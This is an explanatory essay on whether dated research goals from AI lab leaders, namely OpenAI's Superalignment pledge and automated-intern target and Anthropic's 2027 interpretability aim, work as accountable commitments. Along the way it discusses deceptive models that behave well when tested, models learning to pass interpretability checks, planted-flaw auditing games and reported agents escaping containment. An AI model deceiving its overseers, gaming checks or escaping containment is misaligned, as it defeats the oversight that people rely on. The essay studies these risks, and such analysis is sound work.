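# Dated research goals announced by AI lab leaders, and whether they work as commitments

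## What a dated research goal is, and what accountability for one would require

A dated research goal is a public statement that an organisation aims to reach a specific research result by a specific date. Leaders of AI companies have announced several since 2023. In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Six months later, on a livestream, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

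Neither statement is a contract or comes from a formal safety policy, but people may still plan around them. A researcher might consider one when choosing an employer, for example, or a civil servant might use one to work out how soon a rule has to be ready. When others rely on such a statement or judge the speaker by it, it becomes a de facto commitment, whatever the speaker meant. It is harder to say whether anyone then has a claim on the speaker. Two bodies of theory help answer that question: public administration theory on what accountability is, and moral philosophy on when words create duties.

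### The research behind the goals

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because a model's behaviour emerges from a training process, whereas developers write an ordinary program line by line. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, light and trellis but not the exact shape. A model may therefore develop tendencies that nobody wanted, and Amodei worries most about deceiving people and seeking power. On the livestream, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put "value alignment" at the centre of the problem, meaning what a system fundamentally cares about and what it does when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He said that researchers had not solved it.

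Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, which consist of billions of numbers. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that match concepts, and circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. Interpretability matters for alignment because a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it. Amodei likens testing a model only through conversation to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, where the answer can be informative but shouldn't be relied on. He hopes interpretability will provide something closer to a medical scan.

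Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors. A model that writes code for the people training the next model contributes a little to this. A system that ran whole research projects by itself could contribute much more, and each generation might then shorten the wait for the next. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. An automated intern would be a further step towards RSI, which is why OpenAI's dates interest people who will never use the system.

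### Why leaders publish dates

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models. He states his goal in a passage urging researchers to join the field and other companies to put more money into it. He also tells competitors that Anthropic will look for a commercial advantage in interpretability, and that they should invest too if they dislike that.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason on the livestream. He said that sharing the company's research goals was in the public interest, and Pachocki said that he wanted to show outsiders how OpenAI was planning internally. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI added that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems develop inside the labs and how they drive research there. Anthropic gave another reason for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. It says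 a published date works as a "forcing function" that puts pressure on the company to get the work done.

### The parts of a dated goal

A reader can break any dated goal into six parts: who announced it and where, the intended result, the date, how success is measured, who judges it, and what happens if the goal is missed.

Where a goal is announced matters because a chief executive's essay on a personal website does not bind a company as a board-approved policy does, even if the essay uses "we". The result must also be clear enough for people to identify and check. On the same livestream, Altman spoke of an "intern-level AI research assistant" and Pachocki of interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", and a system might fit one description but not the other. Dates can be ambiguous too, since "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A measure of success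 would be a test, a threshold or a list of tasks, preferably one the company set in advance, because a company that chooses the measure afterwards can choose one it has already met. Accountability also requires a judge and a consequence for missing the goal, but neither Amodei nor OpenAI's leaders named an outside judge or a consequence when they announced their goals.

A date can also pass or disappear without a verdict on the goal. The organisation may replace the date with a later one (a moved date), or openly withdraw the goal (a retired goal), or its leaders may stop mentioning the goal without declaring it met, missed or withdrawn (a lapsed goal). A lapsed goal is the hardest for outsiders to spot because there is no announcement.

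A forecaster claims that something will probably happen and has to answer for the evidence. Someone who sets a goal claims to be trying to make it happen, so they have to answer for their effort as well. Altman mixed a forecast with a goal when he called the intern "plausible" by September 2026 and, almost at the same time, described it as the core of OpenAI's research programme.

### Accountability as a relation

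*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about complaints that the European Union lacked accountability. In everyday use the word is mostly praise, close to "responsible" or "open", and he needed a stricter definition to determine whether an institution was accountable at all.

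For a research goal, the actor could be the executive who announced it, the company, or the team that was supposed to deliver it, and outsiders will struggle to tell which of them deserves the blame. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He also notes that people often leave an organisation before anyone can see how their decisions turned out, which could easily happen with a goal set two or four years ahead.

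The forum must be a specific person or institution. Bovens's examples include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. An explanation the actor gives to the world at large does not qualify.

The actor must also be obliged to give the account. Bovens allows this obligation to be formal, as when a minister must appear before parliament; informal, as with a press conference; or self-imposed, as when an organisation voluntarily commissions an audit. He excludes cases where the actor is free to tell any story it likes. After a failure, the account usually has to include reasons as well as facts.

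Next, the forum must be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then pass judgement, for instance by approving an annual account or publicly condemning a decision.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm, who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it he sees only a non-committal supply of information. But he interprets this requirement fairly broadly. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone, and he counts informal consequences such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. One of his examples is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career collapsed amid bad publicity after allegations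 of nepotism. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an auditor can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

Bovens wrote this definition for public bodies, but its elements describe a relationship rather than a public office, so they also apply to a company. Boards, investors, regulators, courts and newspapers could serve as forums for an AI lab. A blog post would not qualify, but an interview might just qualify if a well-informed journalist pressed a chief executive about a missed date and the company's reputation was at stake.

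Altman promised viewers of the livestream an unusual level of transparency, but Bovens says that transparency falls short of accountability. It gives a forum the information it needs, but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Bovens is also cautious about what he calls social accountability, where an organisation answers, largely voluntarily, to interest groups, customers or the general public, because these groups often cannot judge and sanction it. Accountability for a research goal that a lab voluntarily announces to everyone is weak at first for the same reason. It gets stronger only if a body can demand an explanation and penalise a poor one.

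Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, but it can change behaviour beforehand. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgment and adjust their policies to avoid it. If a published date does act as a forcing function, it could do so partly in this way, provided the company expects somebody to ask about it.

### When a stated aim creates a duty

A lab might owe something to the people who relied on its words even if no forum can make it meet that obligation. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to work out what it owes. Scanlon argues that a promise binds because of the assurance it gives to a particular person, and that promising is one case of a wider set of duties about the expectations we create in others. Many earlier philosophers had held that breaking a promise is wrong because it abuses a social convention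 that benefits everybody. Scanlon thought this explanation overlooked the person let down.

The strictest duty falls under what Scanlon calls Principle F, for fidelity. It applies when a speaker voluntarily and intentionally leads a listener to expect that the speaker will do something, knows the listener wants to be assured of it, speaks in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe the listener now has it. Each must also know all this about the other. The speaker then has to do the thing unless the listener consents otherwise or there is some special justification. Thomsen's *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (2011) explains why Scanlon thinks such a strict duty is fair. Listeners want the thing to happen, not just peace of mind, and the burden on speakers is light because they can avoid the duty with a few words, such as "This is what I intend to do,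 but I may change my mind."

Scanlon also proposes three weaker principles. Principle M, quoted in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids manipulating people into doing something by leading them to expect a return that one does not intend to make, when one can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. A lab that announced a safety goal to attract recruits, with no plan to pursue it, would violate this principle. Principle D requires due care not to create reasonable but false expectations in people who stand to lose significantly by relying on them. Under Principle L, anyone who has created such an expectation, on purpose or through negligence, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. As Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explain, only Principle F obliges speakers to do what they said they would do, whereas under the others a warning or compensation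 can be enough.

OpenAI's intern goal is a good test because its leaders hedged it heavily. Pachocki said they might be "quite wrong" about the dates, and Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

The goal does not meet several of Principle F's conditions. Altman led viewers to expect only that an intern was plausible by September 2026, not that there would be one, and he was plainly not trying to assure them of it. It is also doubtful that listeners wanted such an assurance. Many people did not want to hear that automated AI research was definitely coming, and some would have welcomed an assurance that it was not. No single listener could release OpenAI from the goal, either. Missing it would therefore probably not, by itself, breach a duty of fidelity.

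Scanlon's critics would reach that result more easily. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, holds that people bind themselves only when they mean to, and borrows a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells a house and mentions that he intends to build his own home on the empty lot next door. Years later he sells the lot, and the new owner builds a petrol station. Owens thinks the seller need not have wronged anyone, provided that he made no promise and was sincere and reasonable when he spoke. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, attacks Principle F with the case of a student who calms his worried father by listing his reasons for not joining the army. The student is sincere, but he later changes his mind and prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that the student meets Scanlon's conditions and yet does not owe it to his father to stay out of the army. If that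 is right, even an unhedged goal would not oblige a lab to meet it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts Scanlon's view with that of Judith Jarvis Thomson, for whom a promise is an invitation to rely on the speaker by planning around what the speaker will do. A lab that publishes dates so that others can prepare comes closer to promising on Thomson's view than on Scanlon's, though a hedge as broad as Altman's weakens the invitation.

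The duty to warn is much harder to escape, and Owens and Scanlon largely agree on this. Owens imagines someone who tells the organiser of a demonstration that he will probably join it the next day, and that it would be reasonable to keep him a seat on the coach. Although he has not promised to go, he must be sincere, have decent grounds for the prediction, and warn the organiser if he changes his mind, so that somebody else can have the seat. Adding "but don't count on it" does not cancel these obligations unless he means to weaken or take back what he said.

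Altman and Pachocki weakened their claim about the outcome, but not their claim that OpenAI was organising its research around these dates. Pachocki said outright that this was how the company currently planned. If OpenAI later moved a date internally without saying so, viewers would go on believing something false that they had learned from the company and had little chance of correcting for themselves. Its leaders could hardly reply that they expected nobody to use the dates, since they published them because they thought the public ought to know.

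Scanlon's principles of care and loss prevention apply only where someone stands to lose significantly, and a lab speaking to the whole world cannot know who is relying on it, or how much. Many listeners will lose nothing, so the lab's duty is weaker than the one owed to an organiser with a seat to fill. But the duty is also easy to meet, since one public sentence reaches everybody, and Scanlon weighs the burden a duty places on the speaker against the burden its absence would place on others. A lab can therefore be at fault for not saying that it has moved a date or let a goal lapse, even where the miss or lapse is not itself a fault.

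How serious the fault is depends on who relied on the goal. In the essay that contains his 2027 goal, Amodei advised governments not to require interpretability checks yet, because the methods were too undeveloped for a law to specify. A legislator might take that advice and put off a bill until 2028, expecting better tools, then find out that the company had dropped its date in 2026 without telling anyone. Under Scanlon's principles, the legislator would have a fair complaint, but getting an answer would require a forum with the power to compel one.

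## OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI also said the work would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The four years end in July 2027, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

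### The goal and the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains the reasoning behind the goal. Companies aligned their models largely through human supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI expected such methods to fail once models became much smarter than their supervisors, because people could no longer judge the models' work reliably. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to prevent such a system from "going rogue".

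The team planned to have AI do much of the research. It would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. The automated researcher would have to be trustworthy, so the team would start by aligning it. The team would look for a training method that worked even on tasks people find hard to evaluate, partly by having AI systems help assess other AI systems. It would automate the search for problems in the resulting model's behaviour and internal workings. Then it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

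OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said "we're not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic. It did not list the "core technical challenges" it meant to solve, but it explained in a footnote that success would involve evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. So this goal had an outside judge, though a vague one, which Amodei's 2025 goal and OpenAI's intern goal lacked. Researchers in the field have no common body that could decide whether OpenAI had succeeded, let alone make it explain itself, so they are not a forum in Bovens's sense.

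OpenAI also pledged computing power, or compute, writing that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI controlled its own computing budget, but nobody could guarantee the scientific result, because the problem might prove too hard to solve in that time. Its warning that it might not succeed therefore applied to the goal and not to the pledge. The pledge also gave outsiders a way to judge OpenAI's effort separately from its success, since a company can supply the promised resources and still fail.

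The announcement was also a recruitment notice. OpenAI urged machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch", and anyone considering it would have wanted assurance that the team would have enough chips for its experiments. OpenAI also stated the compute pledge without a hedge. Those researchers therefore came closer to meeting the conditions of Scanlon's Principle F than the audience for the intern goal did, although they could not have worked out how much compute OpenAI had promised.

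### How much compute 20% was

A source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. According to the source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

Some outsiders thought OpenAI had promised more than any of these. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece published the same month, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would give the team 20% of its compute, but did not mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. That limit matters a great deal because the pledged amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company adds chips.

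A hypothetical example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) by July 2023, and that its total then doubled every year. The table's unit is the GPU-year, which is one GPU running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, as it grows | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |
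| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest, and in the first year the gap is twentyfold. The bottom two rows have the same total but would lead to very different research programmes. On the back-loaded schedule, the team would spend three years on small experiments and could run large ones only in the final year. Even then, its 17,000 GPUs would be only about 2% of the 800,000 that OpenAI would own in this example.

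If the pledge is read as letting OpenAI provide most of the compute near the end of the four years, it is also nearly impossible to enforce before it expires. However little compute the team received in 2023 or 2024, OpenAI could say the rest was coming.

### What the team received and published

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for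 comment.

No figure for the team's share of compute emerged until April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation. As Tech Brew summarised it, the team got around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. It is hard to believe that OpenAI was still keeping its promise on a back-loaded schedule, although the figure would fit the first year of one if it is a share of the July 2023 total. Nobody appears to have told the team of such a schedule, and OpenAI shut the team down long before the large final allocation could have reached it.

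Kahn's sources were anonymous. They said they feared for their jobs or their vested equity (company shares they had already earned), and some may have had grievances. They disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them agreed that there was a shortage, and Leike confirmed it publicly when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

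In December 2023, the team published a paper describing experiments in which a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a superintelligence. This was one part of the July plan, and far short of an automated alignment researcher. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody knows whether 20% would have been enough to solve the problem, so if OpenAI misses the goal in 2027, nobody will know how much the compute shortage contributed.

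### The resignations and the closure of safety teams

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most work. But Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. The company then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them.

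Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint post and described a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe. Superalignment had existed to prepare for those later models.

OpenAI said it was folding the researchers into its wider research arm. One argument for this reorganisation is that alignment researchers may learn more when they work alongside the people building the models. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

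In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo was by then a public critic of the company, but he also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

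OpenAI later closed or merged other safety teams:

- AGI Readiness studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in 2026 that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team, according to Piedmont Exedra. The same account of her testimony puts the end of Superalignment at that time too, but press reports from May 2024 show that it came earlier.
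- Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams.
- In July 2026, the company merged safety with research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed this in a long line of departures and closures.
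- The Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026 as well, but the company disputes this and says that the team remains, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explained.

None of these other teams had taken on the four-year goal. Closing a team does not prove that its work has stopped, but it does make it harder to find anyone responsible for the goal. Leike and Sutskever set the target and signed the 2023 announcement, but neither works at OpenAI now, and the executives who controlled the budget never signed it. This is how Bovens's problem of many hands usually looks in practice.

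### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, citing the original announcement and Kahn's article. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise, which he described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. He said OpenAI had always meant the compute to go to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". Altman made the same point publicly.

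The 2023 text gave Kwon some support. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main research bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But the text's opening paragraph had introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and Shapira and others concluded that the team would receive the compute.

The bigger change was in what the compute was for. In 2023, OpenAI had distinguished the new team's work from its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer and on misuse, bias and other risks. Kwon's phrase "AI safety" can cover all of that. A company could therefore fulfil his version of the pledge by counting work it would have done anyway, without adding any research on superintelligence.

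In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is separate from the 20% OpenAI pledged in 2023, and it is used for watching models rather than for working out how to align a superintelligence. Yet it might count as a safety effort under Kwon's wording. AI companies have added so much computing power since 2023 that such monitoring alone might even use the equivalent of a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 total.

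The senators had made this answer easier by asking about "research on AI safety" in general. They had also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader of their letter could easily think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. Kwon restored the limit, but his statement contained no figures, so the senators could not use it to check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

### Whether the four-year goal still stands

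OpenAI does not appear to have repeated, revised or withdrawn the four-year goal since the team closed. The announcement is still on its website, with no note about what happened next. Kwon reaffirmed the compute pledge, but that does not mean OpenAI still expected a solution by July 2027.

OpenAI's leaders do not talk as if a solution were close. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said in 2025 that value alignment was unsolved. In September 2026, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination as AI becomes more capable (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Two months later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI would have less need for such limits if it expected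 to solve the core problem by summer 2027.

OpenAI still supports alignment research. It announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and wrote in the announcement that no single organisation could ensure that AGI is safe and beneficial to everyone. OpenAI also still wants to automate research, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal covers AI research in general, and OpenAI has not presented it as a new date for solving alignment.

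The 2023 goal has therefore lapsed, rather than been moved or retired. OpenAI has not missed it yet, because it has until July 2027 to persuade other researchers that it has succeeded. It could also say at any time that it no longer expects to succeed by then, and under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention it probably should if anyone is still planning around the date. A government that took the announcement at face value in 2023 might have expected a tested solution to be available in 2027, and OpenAI's page contains nothing to correct that expectation.

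### Whether anyone faced consequences

The target date has had no visible consequences. It hasn't passed, and the people who publicly questioned OpenAI mostly raised other issues. The senators asked about compute, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued Altman and Brockman for allegedly abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. A federal court in California tried the case in spring 2026.

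That trial brought the team's history into court. Campbell described the closures and said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work for the long term, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A court can make witnesses answer questions, which a journalist or a senator writing letters cannot do, but this case concerned a charity's mission, and the 2023 pledge was at most background evidence. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

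The unmet compute pledge led to bad publicity and a question from senators. Bovens would count both as part of accountability, and OpenAI had to give an account of sorts. But the process stalled when Kwon redefined the pledge. The senators do not seem to have obtained the figures, and nobody made OpenAI give alignment researchers more compute. Altman still runs the company, so his case is not much like that of Edith Cresson, whose career collapsed under bad publicity.

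Lawmakers have kept writing to OpenAI. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan reminded Altman of his statements to Congress about the need for safety requirements, judging him by those statements even though they were never a contract. In September 2026, after reports of OpenAI's agents escaping containment, Blumenthal (2026) asked the company for a list of incidents and argued for mandatory independent audits, which one of his bills would require. An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing records could have settled the 2024 question by adding up the GPU hours.

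The resignations of two senior researchers drew attention to the pledge, but the clearest change that followed was to OpenAI's employment contracts. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it. After the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and promised to fix the paperwork. The senators asked about both these agreements and the compute pledge in their letter, and Kwon promised not to enforce the agreements against current and former employees, with some exceptions.

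OpenAI backed down on the contracts but not on the compute pledge, probably in part because the contracts were much easier to argue about. Their terms were in writing, and each former employee could use a copy to show what they stood to lose. The compute pledge had no schedule or published accounts, and after OpenAI dissolved the team, no group inside the company could point to its own budget and say it was owed more.

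## Anthropic's aim that interpretability detect most model problems by 2027

On 24 April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said the company was "doubling down on interpretability" but made no commitment like OpenAI's compute pledge, and gave no figure for staff, money or computing power. Outsiders can therefore judge only the result, and they have to work out what result he meant.

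### The goal and the longer bet

Amodei gave a slower timetable in the same essay. He saw a realistic path to an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, and said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years. That would be between spring 2030 and spring 2035, at least two years after the end of 2027.

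Amodei could have meant both statements sincerely. Detecting a problem is easier than diagnosing it, just as a doctor can tell that a patient is ill without knowing why. The bet also covered "even very advanced AI", while the goal might cover only the models of 2027. But those models might be very advanced too, since Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

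More likely, the bet was a forecast and the goal was a target. Amodei's bet assumed the field's "current trajectory", and Anthropic intended to speed up progress. He also thought powerful AI might exist by 2027, so he may have picked that year because people would need interpretability by then, whether or not it was likely to be ready. If so, he may have thought Anthropic would probably miss the goal, though he gave no odds.

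The headline of Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, made the goal sound bigger than it was. "Decode" suggests a full understanding of the models, which Amodei did not promise, though the article itself quoted the goal accurately. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* repeated the goal to business readers planning their own use of AI. It also reported that Anthropic had joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability lab.

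"By 2027" could mean by 1 January 2027, which gave Anthropic 20 months from the essay, or by the end of that year, which gave it 32 months, 60% more time. Amodei does not appear to have said which he meant.

### Disclosure instead of compulsory scans

Amodei thought the tools were too immature for governments to require, so he instead wanted a law requiring companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that companies could then learn from each other and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. Anthropic had already suggested a similar rule to California. Amodei also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years might give interpretability time to mature before the most powerful systems arrived.

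This advice fits the 5-to-10-year bet better than the 2027 goal, because if a reliable test were coming by 2027, a legislature could pass a law in 2026 and have it take effect a year or two later. But basing a law on one company's research target would be rash, and Amodei opposed a mandate only "at this stage".

Disclosure could help outsiders judge the goal if companies also disclosed what their tools missed. Anthropic publishes model cards, which describe each model and its test results, and longer risk reports. These run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has since acknowledged a weakness in them: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

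### How to measure "most model problems"

Amodei did not define "problem", but he listed what he hoped a brain scan of a model would reveal, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. These are hard to count on one scale. An auditor might count a tendency to deceive as one problem, but could count thousands of prompts that jailbreak the same model as either one problem or thousands.

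"Most" might mean anything from just over half to nearly all. It also matters whether every problem counts equally. Auditors who found thirty cases of flattery but missed one plan to sabotage the developers would have found 97% of the problems, and few people would call that a success.

A reliable method should work on a new model, for a different team, and when the model has learned to hide what auditors are looking for. Amodei touched on this in a footnote, comparing interpretability to a hidden test set, like exam questions a student never sees in advance. He advised developers to be very hesitant about training a model directly on what interpretability tools show, and not to consult the tools too often during one training run. Otherwise the model might learn to pass the checks without becoming any safer.

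Planted problems are the easiest to measure. Suppose researchers train 40 different flaws into a set of models, and auditors who don't know what the flaws are find 30 of them. The detection rate is 75%, but 40 is a small sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of flaws (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. The auditors could fairly say that they detect more than half of flaws like these, but not that they detect 90%. Even if they had found 39 of the 40, the interval would start at about 87%, so they would need to find all 40 to put the whole interval above 90%.

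None of this transfers easily to natural problems, which arise unintentionally in ordinary training. Suppose the same auditors find 30 natural problems in a new model. That is 75% of the total if the model has 40 and 10% if it has 300, and the auditors couldn't tell from their list which is the case.

Ecologists can't count every fish in a lake either, and the method they use to estimate the total could help here. Two teams would audit the same model separately. Suppose the first finds 30 problems, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the problems, the model has about 50. The teams found 38 between them, so there are about 12 that neither found. But this only works if a problem that one team misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. Teams with the same tools will tend to miss the same problems,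 and a model that concealed its aims would conceal them from both teams. The estimate would then be too low, possibly by a lot.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. People can plant only the problems they think of, and a problem added through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops over a long training run. Detecting 75% of planted problems would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had met its 2027 goal.

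False alarms matter too, since a tool that flagged everything would detect every problem. Suppose auditors use a tool to check 1,000 unusual patterns inside a model, of which 20 are real problems. The tool flags 15 of the 20, but it also flags 5% of the 980 harmless patterns, or 49. Only 15 of its 64 alarms (23%) are real. Auditors would spend most of their time investigating harmless patterns, and they might start to dismiss real alarms too.

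Amodei said that *interpretability* would detect the problems, so a fair test also needs a comparison group that can only question the model and watch what it does. If that group found 28 of the 40 planted flaws and the group with interpretability tools found 30, the tools would have added very little, even though the second group's detection rate would be 75%.

### What the tools could see in April 2025

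Researchers could see only a small part of a model when Amodei wrote his essay. They began by studying individual neurons, the small calculating units in a network, but most neurons in language models turned out to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing that finds combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts.

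Anthropic used this technique to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. It had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist.

Anthropic could also change features. In one demonstration, its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Experiments like this help with detection because they test whether a feature influences what a model does. If researchers found a feature that seemed to represent deception, they could turn it up or down and see whether the model's honesty changed.

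Researchers could detect most of a model's problems while seeing only a few per cent of its concepts if those included the worrying ones, but in 2025 nobody had grounds to assume that they did.

### Auditing games and automated auditors

Amodei's main evidence that these tools could find problems was an auditing game. Anthropic had a "red team" deliberately give a model an alignment problem (Amodei's example was a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task), then asked several "blue teams" to work out what was wrong. He reported that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability.

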